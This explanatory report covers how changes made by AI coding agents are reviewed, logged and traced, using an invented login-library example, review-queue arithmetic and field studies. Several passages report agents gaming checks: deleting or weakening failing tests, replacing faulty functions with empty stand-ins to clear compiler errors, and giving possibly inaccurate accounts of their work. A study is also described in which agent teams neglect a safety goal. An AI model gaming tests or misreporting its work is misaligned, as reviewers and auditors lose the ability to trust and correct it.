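# Tracing system-wide software changes made by AI coding agents

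## How software changes are made, reviewed and audited

Tracing a software change means working back from a program's behaviour to the edits that caused it, and from those edits to the people and tools that made them. To make this possible, software companies keep a history of edits, a discussion page for each proposed change and a list of who approved it. These records work well for changes made by human programmers, because a colleague can ask the programmer months later what they were trying to do. Much code now comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run commands and submit code changes with little or no step-by-step human direction. Agents work faster than people can review, and once a run has ended there may be nobody who can explain what a change was meant to do.

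### What a coding agent is

Earlier AI programming tools suggested the next few lines of code as the programmer typed. The programmer accepted or ignored them, then tested and submitted the work by hand. A coding agent takes over those later steps as well. *How Claude Code works*, the AI company Anthropic's guide to its own agent, gives the example of the instruction "fix the failing tests". The agent may run the tests, read the errors, find, read and edit the relevant files, and run the tests again, using the result of each step to choose the next. It can access the whole project and run any command the developer could, while a completion tool has access only to the current file. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) distinguishes agents by their ability to act on live environments, with privileges delegated by a user or an automated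 process. A one-sentence instruction can therefore lead to hundreds of edits that no person typed or individually accepted.

An agent consists of a model, the neural network that produces text and chooses the next step, and a harness, the software that supplies the model with tools, permissions, memory and instructions. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents and finds the same seven subsystems in all of them, though sometimes in very reduced form. The smallest harness has about 100 lines of code and one tool, a command shell, while Claude Code has 43 tools. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), a cyber security agency, considers that a well-engineered harness can matter as much as the model to an agent's ability to find security flaws. The point also applies to coding agents, so auditors need more than the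 model's name to identify what made a change. The harness also loads standing instruction files from the project at the start of each run, and these shape the agent's work even though they don't appear in the developer's prompts.

A permission system determines whether an action chosen by the model is carried out. Barbaste and colleagues describe four settings in Google's Gemini CLI. The strictest lets the model only read files and propose a plan. The second asks the user before each tool call, the third allows file edits but still asks about shell commands, and the fourth approves everything. Increasingly, a second model approves actions instead of the user. Claude Code now starts by default in a mode where, according to Anthropic, a separate classifier reviews actions. OpenAI's Codex sends commands that would need the user's consent to a reviewing model, and blocks them if the reviewer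 doesn't respond in time. According to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, many developers switch on automatic acceptance, which gives the agent their own full permissions with little oversight. These permission settings apply to individual actions while the agent works, and a separate, later decision determines whether the resulting code can be added to the company's shared code.

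Nine of the eleven agents in the source-code study can also start sub-agents, other agents that each do part of the task. A Claude Code sub-agent works in its own context, or working memory, and returns a summary to the main agent. Its individual tool calls never enter the main agent's context, so if the main agent later explains why a sub-agent changed a file, the explanation is based on that summary.

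### The path of one change

Suppose a company keeps its code in three repositories, which store files along with their history. One holds the account service, which handles logins and passwords, another holds the customer website, and the third holds an administration tool for staff. A developer tells a coding agent to "replace the login library" because the old one no longer receives updates. The agent opens eight pull requests, which are proposals to merge edits into the shared code.

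| No. | Repository | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Account service | Add the new login library beside the old one |
| 2 | Account service | Give each user who logs in a signed token, as well as an entry in the session table |
| 3 | Website | Check the token on each request, and stop consulting the session table |
| 4 | Administration tool | Make the same switch from table to token |
| 5 | Account service | Move the change-password page to the new library |
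| 6 | Account service | Delete the session table, which nothing reads any more |
| 7 | Account service | Remove the tests that call the old library |
| 8 | Account service | Remove the old library |

Each proposal makes sense alone, and reviewers approve all eight. Some weeks later, a customer changes a leaked password, but an intruder who had used it stays logged in. The old library ended all of a user's open logins when the password changed, by deleting that user's entries from the session table. (A login session is the period for which a user stays logged in, whereas an agent's session is one run of the agent.) The new tokens stay valid until they expire, and none of the eight pull requests added a way to cancel them. This is a system-wide change, meaning a change in how a whole software system behaves that results from several edits and may not be visible in any one of them.

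Pull request 3 shows what records a change leaves on its way to users. The change begins with the developer's instruction. The first record is the session log, which holds the prompts, context, tool calls, results, edits and approvals of one agent run. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file, by default on the developer's machine. For scripted runs, Anthropic also provides an option not to save the session.

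The agent then makes a commit, a saved set of edits in a version-control system, with an author, a time and a message. In Git, the most common such system, each commit is identified by a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its contents and the identifiers before it, so altering an old commit changes the identifiers of all that follow. This makes changes to a commit's contents, including the author's name, detectable, but it does not verify that the name is correct. Agents differ in how much they record. Commits from GitHub's cloud agent list the agent as author and the person who set the task as co-author, and GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced the addition of a permanent link to the session log in the commit message. Claude Code has a setting that lets users change or remove the line crediting the agent.

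In the pull request, reviewers see the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the code before and after. In the example, it shows one file on the website that now checks a token. The page also keeps the description, usually written by the agent, and the reviewers' comments. Automated tests run against the proposed code, and the hosting platform stores their result as a status check. A green mark doesn't always mean that the code passed adequate tests. Under the rules in GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required check counts as satisfied if it succeeded or if the platform skipped it. Unless the company ties a check to one particular application, any person or program with write access can set its result. OWASP also warns that agents get tests to pass by deleting the failing ones or weakening what they assert. Pull request 7 in the example removes tests for a legitimate reason, since they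 call a library that is about to be removed. But if one of them also verifies that a password change ends other logins, that behavior will no longer be covered by that test.

When a reviewer approves a change, GitHub stores the exact diff they approved, and a company can set it to cancel the approval if the diff later changes. The rules are stricter for GitHub's own cloud agent, which cannot approve or merge its own pull requests, according to GitHub's documentation. The person who asked for the work cannot approve it either, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, so a second person must review it.

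It is less clear how many humans a general standard would require. SLSA, an industry framework for securing how software is produced, requires at its highest level for source code that two trusted persons agree to every change, either an uploader and a reviewer or two reviewers. SLSA's *Source* defines a trusted person as a human. On a plain reading, a change that an agent uploads therefore needs two human reviewers, unless the company counts the developer who typed the instruction as the uploader, even though that developer may never have read the code. The framework also permits a standing exception for a "trusted robot", provided that nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or code. This exception is meant for programs such as Dependabot, which updates outside libraries, and is a poor fit for an agent that does whatever one developer's prompt asks.

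Merging adds the approved commits to the main branch, the line of development from which the company releases its software. SLSA requires the platform to record when the branch changed, who changed it and which revision it now points to. GitHub can merge automatically once the conditions are met, so the merge may not involve a person. By default, the conditions do not apply to administrators, so a merge may have bypassed them even where a rule exists.

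Deployment, the last step, puts the merged code on the machines that serve users. The key record at this step lists which commit ran where, and when it started and stopped running. In the example, the website, the administration tool and the account service deploy separately. An engineer who wants to know when customers' old logins began to survive a password change needs the deployment times, because the merge times show only when the code became available for release.

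### Logs, provenance and traceability

The audit pipeline is the set of reviews, automated checks, approvals and logs that lets an organisation show later what changed, who authorised it and why. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the core of this pipeline in a control on configuration changes, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*. Under this control, an organisation reviews each proposed change, approves or rejects it with security in mind, documents the decision, carries out approved changes and keeps the records for a set time.

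Logging means recording events as they happen. NIST's glossary defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. One of its definitions of an *audit trail* is stricter, requiring a record sufficient to reconstruct the sequence of events around an operation. Many logs don't meet that requirement. Even a very good log can miss a fault, as the login example shows. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* lists password changes among the events a system may need to log, so the company probably has a record of the customer's password change, correct to the second. But the log has no entry for the fault, which is that the system no longer performs a deletion it used to perform.

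NIST defines *provenance* as the chronology of a system or component's origin, development, ownership, location and changes. Unlike a log, which covers a period of time, provenance is tied to a particular system or component. For code that an agent wrote, it records the instruction, agent, model, inputs and checks behind that code. Organisations can issue provenance as an attestation, a signed statement about how a piece of software was produced or checked. SLSA requires the platform to create its attestations at the moment the branch is updated, because an account written afterwards is weaker evidence.

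NIST defines traceability as a discernible association between two or more items, such as a requirement and a test, and NASA's software engineering handbook says the association should be discernible in both directions. A software change is therefore traceable if people can follow it back to its cause and forward to its effects. The invented company could have complete logs in all three repositories and provenance for every line, and still lack traceability if nothing links the eight pull requests to one another and to the developer's instruction that prompted them. Tracing backward is easier, because linking pull request 3 to the instruction only requires storing an identifier. Tracing forward from pull request 3 to its effect, a login that stays valid after the password is changed, requires somebody to have worked out what the edit does in combination with the others.

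### The auditor's questions

Someone who investigates the surviving logins, whether an outside auditor or the company's own engineer, needs answers to six questions:

1. What changed?
2. Who or what changed it?
3. On whose instruction?
4. Why?
5. On what evidence did the company accept it?
6. Is the record complete?

For the first question, the version history records which lines changed in each pull request, but it doesn't show how login behavior changed, which is what the customer noticed. The second question can't be answered with only a name in the author field, because so much depends on the harness. OWASP recommends an audit trail that records the approving developer, the AI tool and the model version. On the third question, the developer asked only for a new login library. Every other choice, including the move from a session table to tokens, came from the agent, a sub-agent, a standing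 instruction file or a document the agent read while working.

Conventional audit records are least useful for answering the fourth question, why a change was made. NIST lists six things that a record of an event must establish: what type of event occurred, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and the identity of those involved. The list does not include the reason for the event, although organisations may add their own fields. This gap did less harm with human programmers, because someone remembered the reason. An agent's reason, if it is recorded at all, is in the session log or in the agent's own description of its work, and that description may be wrong.

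On the fifth question, the example's record of eight approvals and eight sets of passing tests looks more complete than it is, because each approval covers only one diff. No pull request proposed the full replacement of the login library, so no reviewer approved it.

The answer to the sixth question affects how far anyone can rely on the answers to the other five, and it is hard to establish because a missing record rarely leaves a sign that it is missing. From the repository, a run whose session log the developer never saved looks much like a run whose log is on a laptop. Systems also lose records in ordinary operation. NIST, for example, mentions overwriting the oldest entries as a possible response to a logging failure such as full storage. A tamper-evident log makes later changes to its entries detectable, but it doesn't show what was never recorded. Barbaste and colleagues found large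 differences in record-keeping between agents already in wide use. Pi keeps an append-only history of each session, to which the software adds entries without rewriting earlier ones, and they judge that this history also serves as a complete audit trail. Hermes, one of the largest systems they examined, has no append-only audit log.

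## How coding agents outrun human review

A recorded approval is weak evidence if the reviewer had no time to read the change. A developer who runs several agents can start many jobs the size of the login replacement each day, but the company has no more reviewers than before.

### Review as a queue

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes the mismatch with two rates. The arrival rate, λ, is the average number of pull requests that come in per day. The review rate, μ, is the average number that reviewers can get through per day if they never run out of work. In the simplest version, which textbooks call the M/M/1 queue, a single reviewer takes pull requests in order of arrival. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the mean time from a pull request's arrival to the end of its review is

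W = 1 / (μ − λ)

The formula follows from the fact that, over a long period, the queue grows from n to n + 1 pull requests as often as it shrinks from n + 1 back to n. If pₙ is the share of time with n pull requests waiting or under review, then λpₙ = μpₙ₊₁, so each share is λ/μ times the one before it. The average number of pull requests in the queue is therefore λ/(μ − λ). Under Little's law, this average equals the arrival rate λ times the average time W that each pull request spends in the queue, so W = 1/(μ − λ).

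Suppose a team can review 40 pull requests in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes.

| Arriving per day (λ) | Share of review capacity in use | Mean time to end of review | Mean number in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 24 minutes | 1 |
| 36 | 90% | a quarter of a day | 9 |
| 39 | 97.5% | one day | 39 |
| 60 | more than 100% | no stable value | grows by 20 a day |

Three extra pull requests a day, an increase of about 8%, lengthen the wait from two hours to a full day. When arrivals exceed review capacity, the formula no longer applies, and the backlog grows by λ − μ a day. At 60 arrivals a day, 400 pull requests are unreviewed after 20 working days, and clearing them would take ten days even if the agents stopped submitting new ones.

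In the model, pull requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones, and nobody withdraws a pull request because of the wait. Agents often submit related work in batches, which lengthens the wait even if the daily average stays the same. Revisions also add to the load. If a quarter of all reviews lead to a revision that needs another review, 30 new pull requests a day require 40 reviews, which is the team's whole capacity.

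The least realistic assumption is that the review rate, μ, is fixed. A team that receives 60 pull requests a day can avoid a backlog by spending a little under eight minutes on each one instead of 12. So a short queue alone doesn't show whether reviewers are coping or have stopped reading closely.

In *my rust contributions in 2025*, Kobzol (2026), an experienced maintainer of the Rust programming language, reports reviewing 976 pull requests in a year, up from 421 the year before. That is about four per working day, and he also opened nearly 1,500 of his own. At OpenAI, three engineers who had Codex write a product from scratch merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months, or 3.5 per engineer per day. At that rate, a person could still have looked at each one.

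*Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (2026), an account from a Microsoft team, reports that the team's nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests on 21 October 2026, about 135 each. If they had done nothing but review for eight hours, they would have had about three and a half minutes for each, so human review of every change was no longer plausible. Instead, automated checks and AI reviewers examined every change, and the engineers concentrated on higher-risk changes, effects on production, and cases where the checks or reviewers disagreed. The count is for a single day and may not be typical.

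### Two large rewrites

Pull requests vary enormously in size, so lines of code are sometimes a better measure of the load on reviewers. The clearest cases are two rewrites from 2026, in which agents translated a large program into Rust.

Bun is a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents ported 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising up to 64 Claude agents at a time. The agents made 6,502 commits, not counting merges, with as many as 695 in one hour. At their fastest, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The change that Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines.

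Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. He tried the process on three files before extending it to all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others looked for faults. The reviewers received the diff without the writer's reasoning and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. A fourth agent applied the corrections. The translated code then produced about 16,000 compiler errors. The agents at first tried to clear them by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, and Sumner changed their instructions to stop this.

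The last check was Bun's existing test suite, which has about 60,000 tests and, on Linux, nearly 1.4 million assertions. Sumner merged the port when the whole suite passed on all six platforms. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and that he confirmed by hand that the tests were running. He also read "a lot of the code" alongside the original, but not all of it.

Published code inspection rates show why he couldn't have. In 1976, Michael Fagan, who developed formal inspections at IBM, gave a rate of about 150 statements an hour. SmartBear, a company that sells review software, advises reviewers to stay below 500 lines an hour. Even at 500, one person would need about 250 eight-hour days to read the lines that the Bun port added. Finishing in 11 days would have taken 23 people doing nothing but reading, or about 76 at Fagan's rate. These comparisons are rough, since a line and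 a statement are different units and translated code may be quicker to read than new code, but no plausible adjustment would let one engineer read all the added lines in 11 days.

GitHub's port was slower, and human review played a larger part. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who drove the work, estimated that it took about $120,000 in AI usage and three weeks of his own time. The team ported one component per pull request, directly on the main branch, and shipped 135 releases during the port. A fault in one component could therefore show up in use before the team had ported the rest. Bun's port, by contrast, reached the main branch all at once, though well before a stable release.

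InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) lists automated testing, human review and 128 pull requests as parts of the process. If those pull requests carried all of the new code, they averaged 6,250 lines each, or more than 12 hours of reading at SmartBear's upper limit. At that speed, three full-time readers could just about have kept up with the whole port. Toub's teammates reviewed the work, but Jovanović points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) that no human read all 800,000 lines. Toub writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. Reading all of it would have added back a good part of the cost that the agents removed.

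Anthropic and Microsoft sell coding agents, and both published these accounts after the projects had succeeded. The rewrites show what coding agents can do with a careful engineer and an existing program to copy, but they are a poor guide to the average pull request.

### What field studies have measured

Data on more ordinary work come mainly from public GitHub projects. OpenAI's Codex opened more than 400,000 pull requests there within two months of its release, according to research cited in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026).

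Agarwal and colleagues also collected their own data. They sampled 3,000 of 16,317 GitHub projects with pull requests from both agents and people, and retrieved the histories of 2,860, covering more than 2.5 million pull requests up to February 2026. They identified agents from account names, branch names and commit details. This method misses code that a person wrote with an agent's help and submitted as their own.

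In mid-2025, projects merged more than half of agents' pull requests without any human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for people's pull requests. Over the same period, the median time to merge rose from roughly 20 minutes to between two and three hours for agents, and from about five hours to eight for people. In the queue model, people's pull requests would also slow down if agents' work took up the same reviewers' time. More careful reading would also slow merges, and merge times can't distinguish between the two explanations.

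Discussion was thinner on agents' pull requests, and half of them received no review comments at all, compared with 38% of people's. There was also a marked difference in who took part:

| Who reviewed the pull request | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No human | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

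These figures average the shares of individual projects over the whole period, so a small project counts as much as a large one and the unreviewed share is higher than the latest monthly rate. They treat the person who started an agent as the author of its pull request. By that definition, someone independent looked at 25% of agents' pull requests, compared with 48% of people's. If the agent counts as the author instead, the person who started it counts as an independent reviewer, and the agents' figure rises to 65.5%. The two-person rule in SLSA, the industry framework described earlier, raises the same difficulty. A company's reported rate of independent review is therefore ambiguous unless the company says whether the person who started the agent counts as an author or a reviewer.

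Other studies disagree about even more basic quantities. Agarwal and colleagues found that some report larger pull requests from agents than from people, while others report smaller ones. Several studies also found that agents' pull requests are merged less often than people's, but another found that some agents' are merged more often. Many of these studies use the same dataset but select different agents, projects and thresholds. Figures from individual projects are more certain but apply only to those projects. Microsoft counted 878 pull requests from Copilot's agent over ten months in the main repository of .NET, its platform for building applications. Maintainers merged 535 of them, or 61%. The rest added no code but still took up reviewers' attention.

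Studies also conflict on whether scrutiny is increasing. The falling share of unreviewed pull requests suggests that projects have become more careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu et al., 2026) followed individual reviewers of agents' code and found the opposite, with approvals rising and comments falling over time. Both can be true if more pull requests get a reviewer while each reviewer looks less closely. This would be awkward for an auditor, who can easily count approvals but can't easily measure how carefully reviewers read the code.

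*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) matched about 800 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with similar projects that had not. It used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in the two groups over the same months so that a trend affecting all projects isn't mistaken for an effect of Cursor. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis, which looks for likely faults without running the program, rose by about 30%, and code complexity rose by about 41%. Both increases lasted, and the researchers found that they contributed to the later slowdown.

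The study didn't measure review itself, and Cursor in 2024 and early 2025 was far less capable than current agents. Still, the study suggests that a burst of new code, which raises λ for a month or two, can lower μ for much longer if the code is harder to understand. The simple queue leaves out this effect.

### How reviewers respond to overload

Agarwal and colleagues studied what programmers write about code review to learn what reviewers think, which merge times and comment counts don't show. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, filtered them for relevance and drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. A language model labelled the claims in each document and attached a verbatim quotation to each label. From the resulting 4,838 labels, the researchers manually developed a theory with 26 factors and 67 causal links between them.

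They present these links as hypotheses and have not tested them. Some of the documents are vendors' marketing, others may be AI-generated, and enthusiastic early adopters post more than most people. The theory is mainly useful for separating mechanisms that look alike in the data. For instance, a merge after ten minutes could come from a skilled reviewer, good tools or someone who didn't read the code.

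In these accounts, reviewers most often respond to a heavy load by skimming. One document describes an engineer with 200 AI-generated pull requests in a sprint, a planning period that often lasts two weeks, as "skimming, not reading". The reviewer still opens every pull request but looks for fewer kinds of problem. In the login example, a reviewer with eight minutes for pull request 6 could confirm that nothing reads the session table any more and approve its deletion. To find out what else deleting a user's entries used to do, the reviewer would have to open the old library, which is outside the diff. A hurried reviewer almost certainly won't do that, and even one with more time might not.

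Reviewers also approve code on trust. AI-written code tends to look tidy and conventional, and several practitioners report that this lowers their guard. Untidy code from a human colleague can hint that the author was confused, but an agent's mistakes may be in code as neat as the rest. Fatigue also makes reviewers less careful, since many programmers find hours of reading generated code more tiring than writing their own. Some reviewers are suspicious instead and read every line. They probably catch more mistakes but review fewer pull requests a day, so their colleagues' queue gets longer.

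The third response is to rely on tests. If all the checks pass, a reviewer may treat approval as a formality. Agarwal and colleagues found that, among projects that merge some pull requests without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 41% of refactors (changes to the structure of code that should not alter its behavior) and 25% of bug fixes. They take this as a sign that projects give more attention to changes that seem riskier. But once a team relies on tests instead of reading the code, a change to the tests is among the riskiest it can merge. Pull request 7 in the login example, which removes tests for the old library, is the sort of change that would be merged unread.

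None of these shortcuts leaves a distinct trace in the audit pipeline, which records an approval the same way whether the reviewer spent an hour on the diff or 30 seconds. The time between a pull request's opening and its approval is at best a hint of how long the review took, because the request may sit untouched for a day before someone skims it.

Agarwal and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. People learn how a system works partly by reviewing changes to it, so a team that skims its reviews builds up what practitioners call comprehension debt, a gap between the code it owns and the code it understands. Later reviews take longer or catch less, which adds to the pressure to skim. The gap is harder to close when agents wrote the code, because often no author can explain the reasoning behind it. Some teams have responded by letting AI systems review most changes or by no longer using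 pull requests for human approval.

### When tests can replace line-by-line reading

Reading code line by line is slow and people miss things, so a company may reasonably prefer other evidence. The case for skipping it is strongest for ports, where the old program defines correct behavior in detail. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used Claude Code and Codex to translate part of a JavaScript engine, the software that runs JavaScript code, from C++ into about 25,000 lines of Rust. The developer required both versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output and reported that nothing that had worked before was broken. In this case, comparing the outputs by machine gives better evidence than a reviewer's impression that the two pieces of code look equivalent.

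The method works best when a program always gives the same output for the same input, and when the output contains everything that matters. Much software doesn't meet these conditions. Its behavior may depend on timing, the state of other systems or what a user did earlier, so comparing a few outputs covers only a small part of what can happen. A test suite has a similar limit. Scott Chacon had agents write a new version of Git in Rust that passes more than 99% of Git's own suite of over 42,000 tests, but he warns users that "it's not tested", meaning that passing a suite is different from working reliably in real use.

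Bun's port gives an idea of what gets past review. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed, which is few for a million added lines. He also counts 128 bugs from the last Zig release that the new version fixes. No comparable port by human programmers exists, so nobody can say whether people reading every line would have done better.

One of them came from a difference between Zig and Rust. Both versions contained an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true while the program runs, and this assertion also updated a list that the development server needed. Zig runs such a statement in every build. The Rust version used a form that the compiler removes from the builds users get, which removed the update too. The feature worked in the developers' debugging builds but broke for some users.

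Another fault came from a placeholder. The port set the size of a memory block to 64, where the original had used at least 2,048, with a comment marking the number as a stand-in until a later phase. This cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. The code passed AI review, and it passed the full test suite because no test used that many files. A person who read the comment would probably have asked whether the later phase had happened.

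Engineer's Codex says that agents tend to miss an old system's undocumented behavior. Review can also remain the slowest step even when there are tests. In *i shipped rust i cant write rust*, Danjou moved a command-line tool from Python to Rust, using the old code as the standard of correctness, and found that review still limited how fast the work went.

Tests can replace much of the work of reading code if they check the behavior that users depend on, they existed before the change, the agent can't weaken them, and someone confirms that they ran. It also helps if the tests don't depend on the code being replaced. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript and exercised the program from outside, so they worked on the Rust version without translation.

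The login replacement fails on several of these counts. It was partly a port, but the agent also changed the design, so the old and new versions would not behave identically. Pull request 7 also removed the tests that described the old behavior. An external test could have caught the fault by logging in on two devices, changing the password on one, and checking that the other was logged out. This test would have run with whichever library was in place, and it would have failed when pull request 3 reached the website, because the website then stopped consulting the session table. But somebody would have had to know that customers relied on this behavior and write the test beforehand. A new feature has no earlier version to compare against, so somebody has to decide what correct behavior is before any test can check it.

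## Why a system-wide change is hard to reconstruct from its parts

Suppose the company in the login example has kept every diff, approval, test result and deployment time. An engineer investigating the surviving logins can read all these records in a day and still not find the cause in any one of them, because the fault comes from how the edits combine.

### One effect in three repositories

An engineer might start by looking for the edit that introduced the fault. Git's bisect command does this by testing a version halfway through the history, ruling out one half and repeating. It searches one repository at a time, but the running system combines versions from three. The account service has seven possible versions (the original and one after each of its six pull requests), and the website and the administration tool have two each, which makes 7 × 2 × 2 = 28 combinations. If the company deployed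 one change at a time, only nine combinations ever ran, and the engineer needs the deployment records to know which nine.

Testing these combinations shows that either pull request 3 or pull request 5 alone is enough to cause the fault on the website. With pull request 3, the website stops checking the session table, so deleting a user's entries no longer logs anyone out. With pull request 5, the new library doesn't delete the entries when a password changes. Under a common test of causation, something is a cause only if the effect wouldn't have happened without it. Neither edit passes this test, because old logins would still have survived if the company had merged only the other one. For the same reason, reverting just one of them wouldn't repair the fault.

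A reviewer who saw all the edits together might have noticed. But if the company assigns each of the eight pull requests at random to one of five reviewers, the chance that the same reviewer gets all eight is 5 × (1/5)⁸, or 1 in 78,125. On average, about four of the five reviewers get at least one of the pull requests.

Companies usually assign reviews by repository, so one person might well see all six changes to the account service but neither of the other two. Even reading all eight diffs might not be enough to reconstruct the change. If the old library is an outside package, pull request 8 shows only that a name was removed from a list.

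### Dependencies, configuration and infrastructure

Some causes aren't in any of the diffs. For example, the lifetime of a login token is often a setting stored apart from the code. With a lifetime of 15 minutes, the fault would be minor, since the intruder would soon have to log in again. The fault would become serious if an engineer later raised the lifetime to 30 days so that customers could log in less often, even though nothing the agent wrote had changed.

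Infrastructure can also make a change hard to trace. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes a 2021 outage that began with a program that lowered a service's quota, its permitted share of computing resources, whenever the service seemed to use less than it had. The program received wrong usage figures for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. Google's system held the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it never notified anyone, and the reduction took effect and caused the outage. An investigator who started from the affected service's edit history could have searched for a long time, because a separate program had cut the quota while working as designed.

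Written descriptions of a system's structure are only partly reliable. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checked the instruction files that developers write for agents in 3,346 open-source projects. Only an estimated 2.2% of statements about where files are were wrong. Rules about which parts of the code may use which others were much less reliable. The code already broke 33 of 184 such rules (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. An investigator who trusts such a rule may dismiss a connection that exists.

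### Change-impact analysis

Change-impact analysis estimates, before a merge, what else an edit could affect. A tool builds a graph with an arrow from each piece of code to every piece that depends on it. It follows the arrows from the edited code until it reaches nothing new, and everything it has reached is the impact set. A static analysis takes the arrows from the source code and tends to include many pieces that the edit won't affect. A dynamic analysis records which pieces interact while the program runs, so it misses any interaction that didn't occur in the recorded runs.

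Static tools miss connections too. Ghimire and Damian cite a benchmark in which ten dependency checkers found an average of 77% of the dependencies in test code. If a tool had a 77% chance of finding each link, independently of the others, it would find all three links in a three-link chain about 46% of the time (0.77³).

In the login example, the session table in the database connects the account service and the website, and a graph of one repository's function calls would leave that table out. It is more useful to ask what changes the table, and why, before pull request 3, because by pull request 6 nothing reads it any more. A tool that covered all three repositories, the database and the old library could list the deletion that happens when a password changes, but somebody would still have to recognise that this deletion was how the company logged intruders out.

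Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues for recording such knowledge in advance. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she writes that accidents usually follow some kind of change and that companies often skip their own procedures for assessing changes. She proposes writing down the assumptions a design's safety depends on and watching for signs that they no longer hold. Here, one such assumption would be that deleting a session entry logs the user out, which stopped being true on the website with pull request 3.

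### Discarded prompts and unrepeatable runs

A diff contains only the solution that the agent kept. Suppose the agent first tried to preserve the session table, hit an error in the new library and switched to tokens. That error explains the whole design. If the company didn't save the agent's log, nobody can recover the explanation, because the agent starts its next session with no memory of the last.

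The exact wording of the prompt can also matter. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) cites work by Konrad and colleagues in which changing only the wording led agents to build structurally different systems for the same task. Standing instruction files remain in the repository, but they rarely include reasons. In a census of popular GitHub projects that Ghimire and Damian cite, 74% of the directives to agents had no stated reason.

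If the log is gone, an investigator might run the agent again with the same instruction, but this would establish little because the new run could produce a different solution. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models, each in two harnesses and at two randomness settings, ten times on 500 programming tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. Runs with identical settings often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the small early differences grew into different solutions. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five.

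Setting the randomness to zero didn't make the runs repeatable, because small differences in how servers round numbers and group requests can change the model's next word. Commercial agents' runs are even harder to repeat. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), the traces these agents leave often omit which model did the work, and many of the models are closed and run only on the vendor's servers. A second run of the login replacement would be evidence of what such an agent can do, but only weak evidence of what this one did, because it might keep the session table and produce no fault.

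### Sub-agents and diffusion of responsibility

When a main agent divides a job among sub-agents, each can do its own part properly while none checks the whole. Psychologists call the human version diffusion of responsibility, where people are less likely to act on a problem when others could act instead. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of AI agents can behave worse than the same model alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) followed up by testing whether diffusion of responsibility also occurs among AI agents.

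In the main experiment, agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict by design. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each. Even if the program discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of one manager and eight coders, all using the same model, and repeated each setup about 30 times.

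Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested. It was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the other two. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How well a model performs alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

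To find the reason, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed the missed cases and tried to fix them. Agents in teams did all three less often. The researchers then estimated how much of each setup's advantage over the plain team remained after they accounted for these behaviors.

| Setup | Sepsis cases caught, compared with the plain team | Share of the difference linked to testing, noticing and fixing |
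|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | +24.1 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with both document and lead | +31.8 points | 62% |

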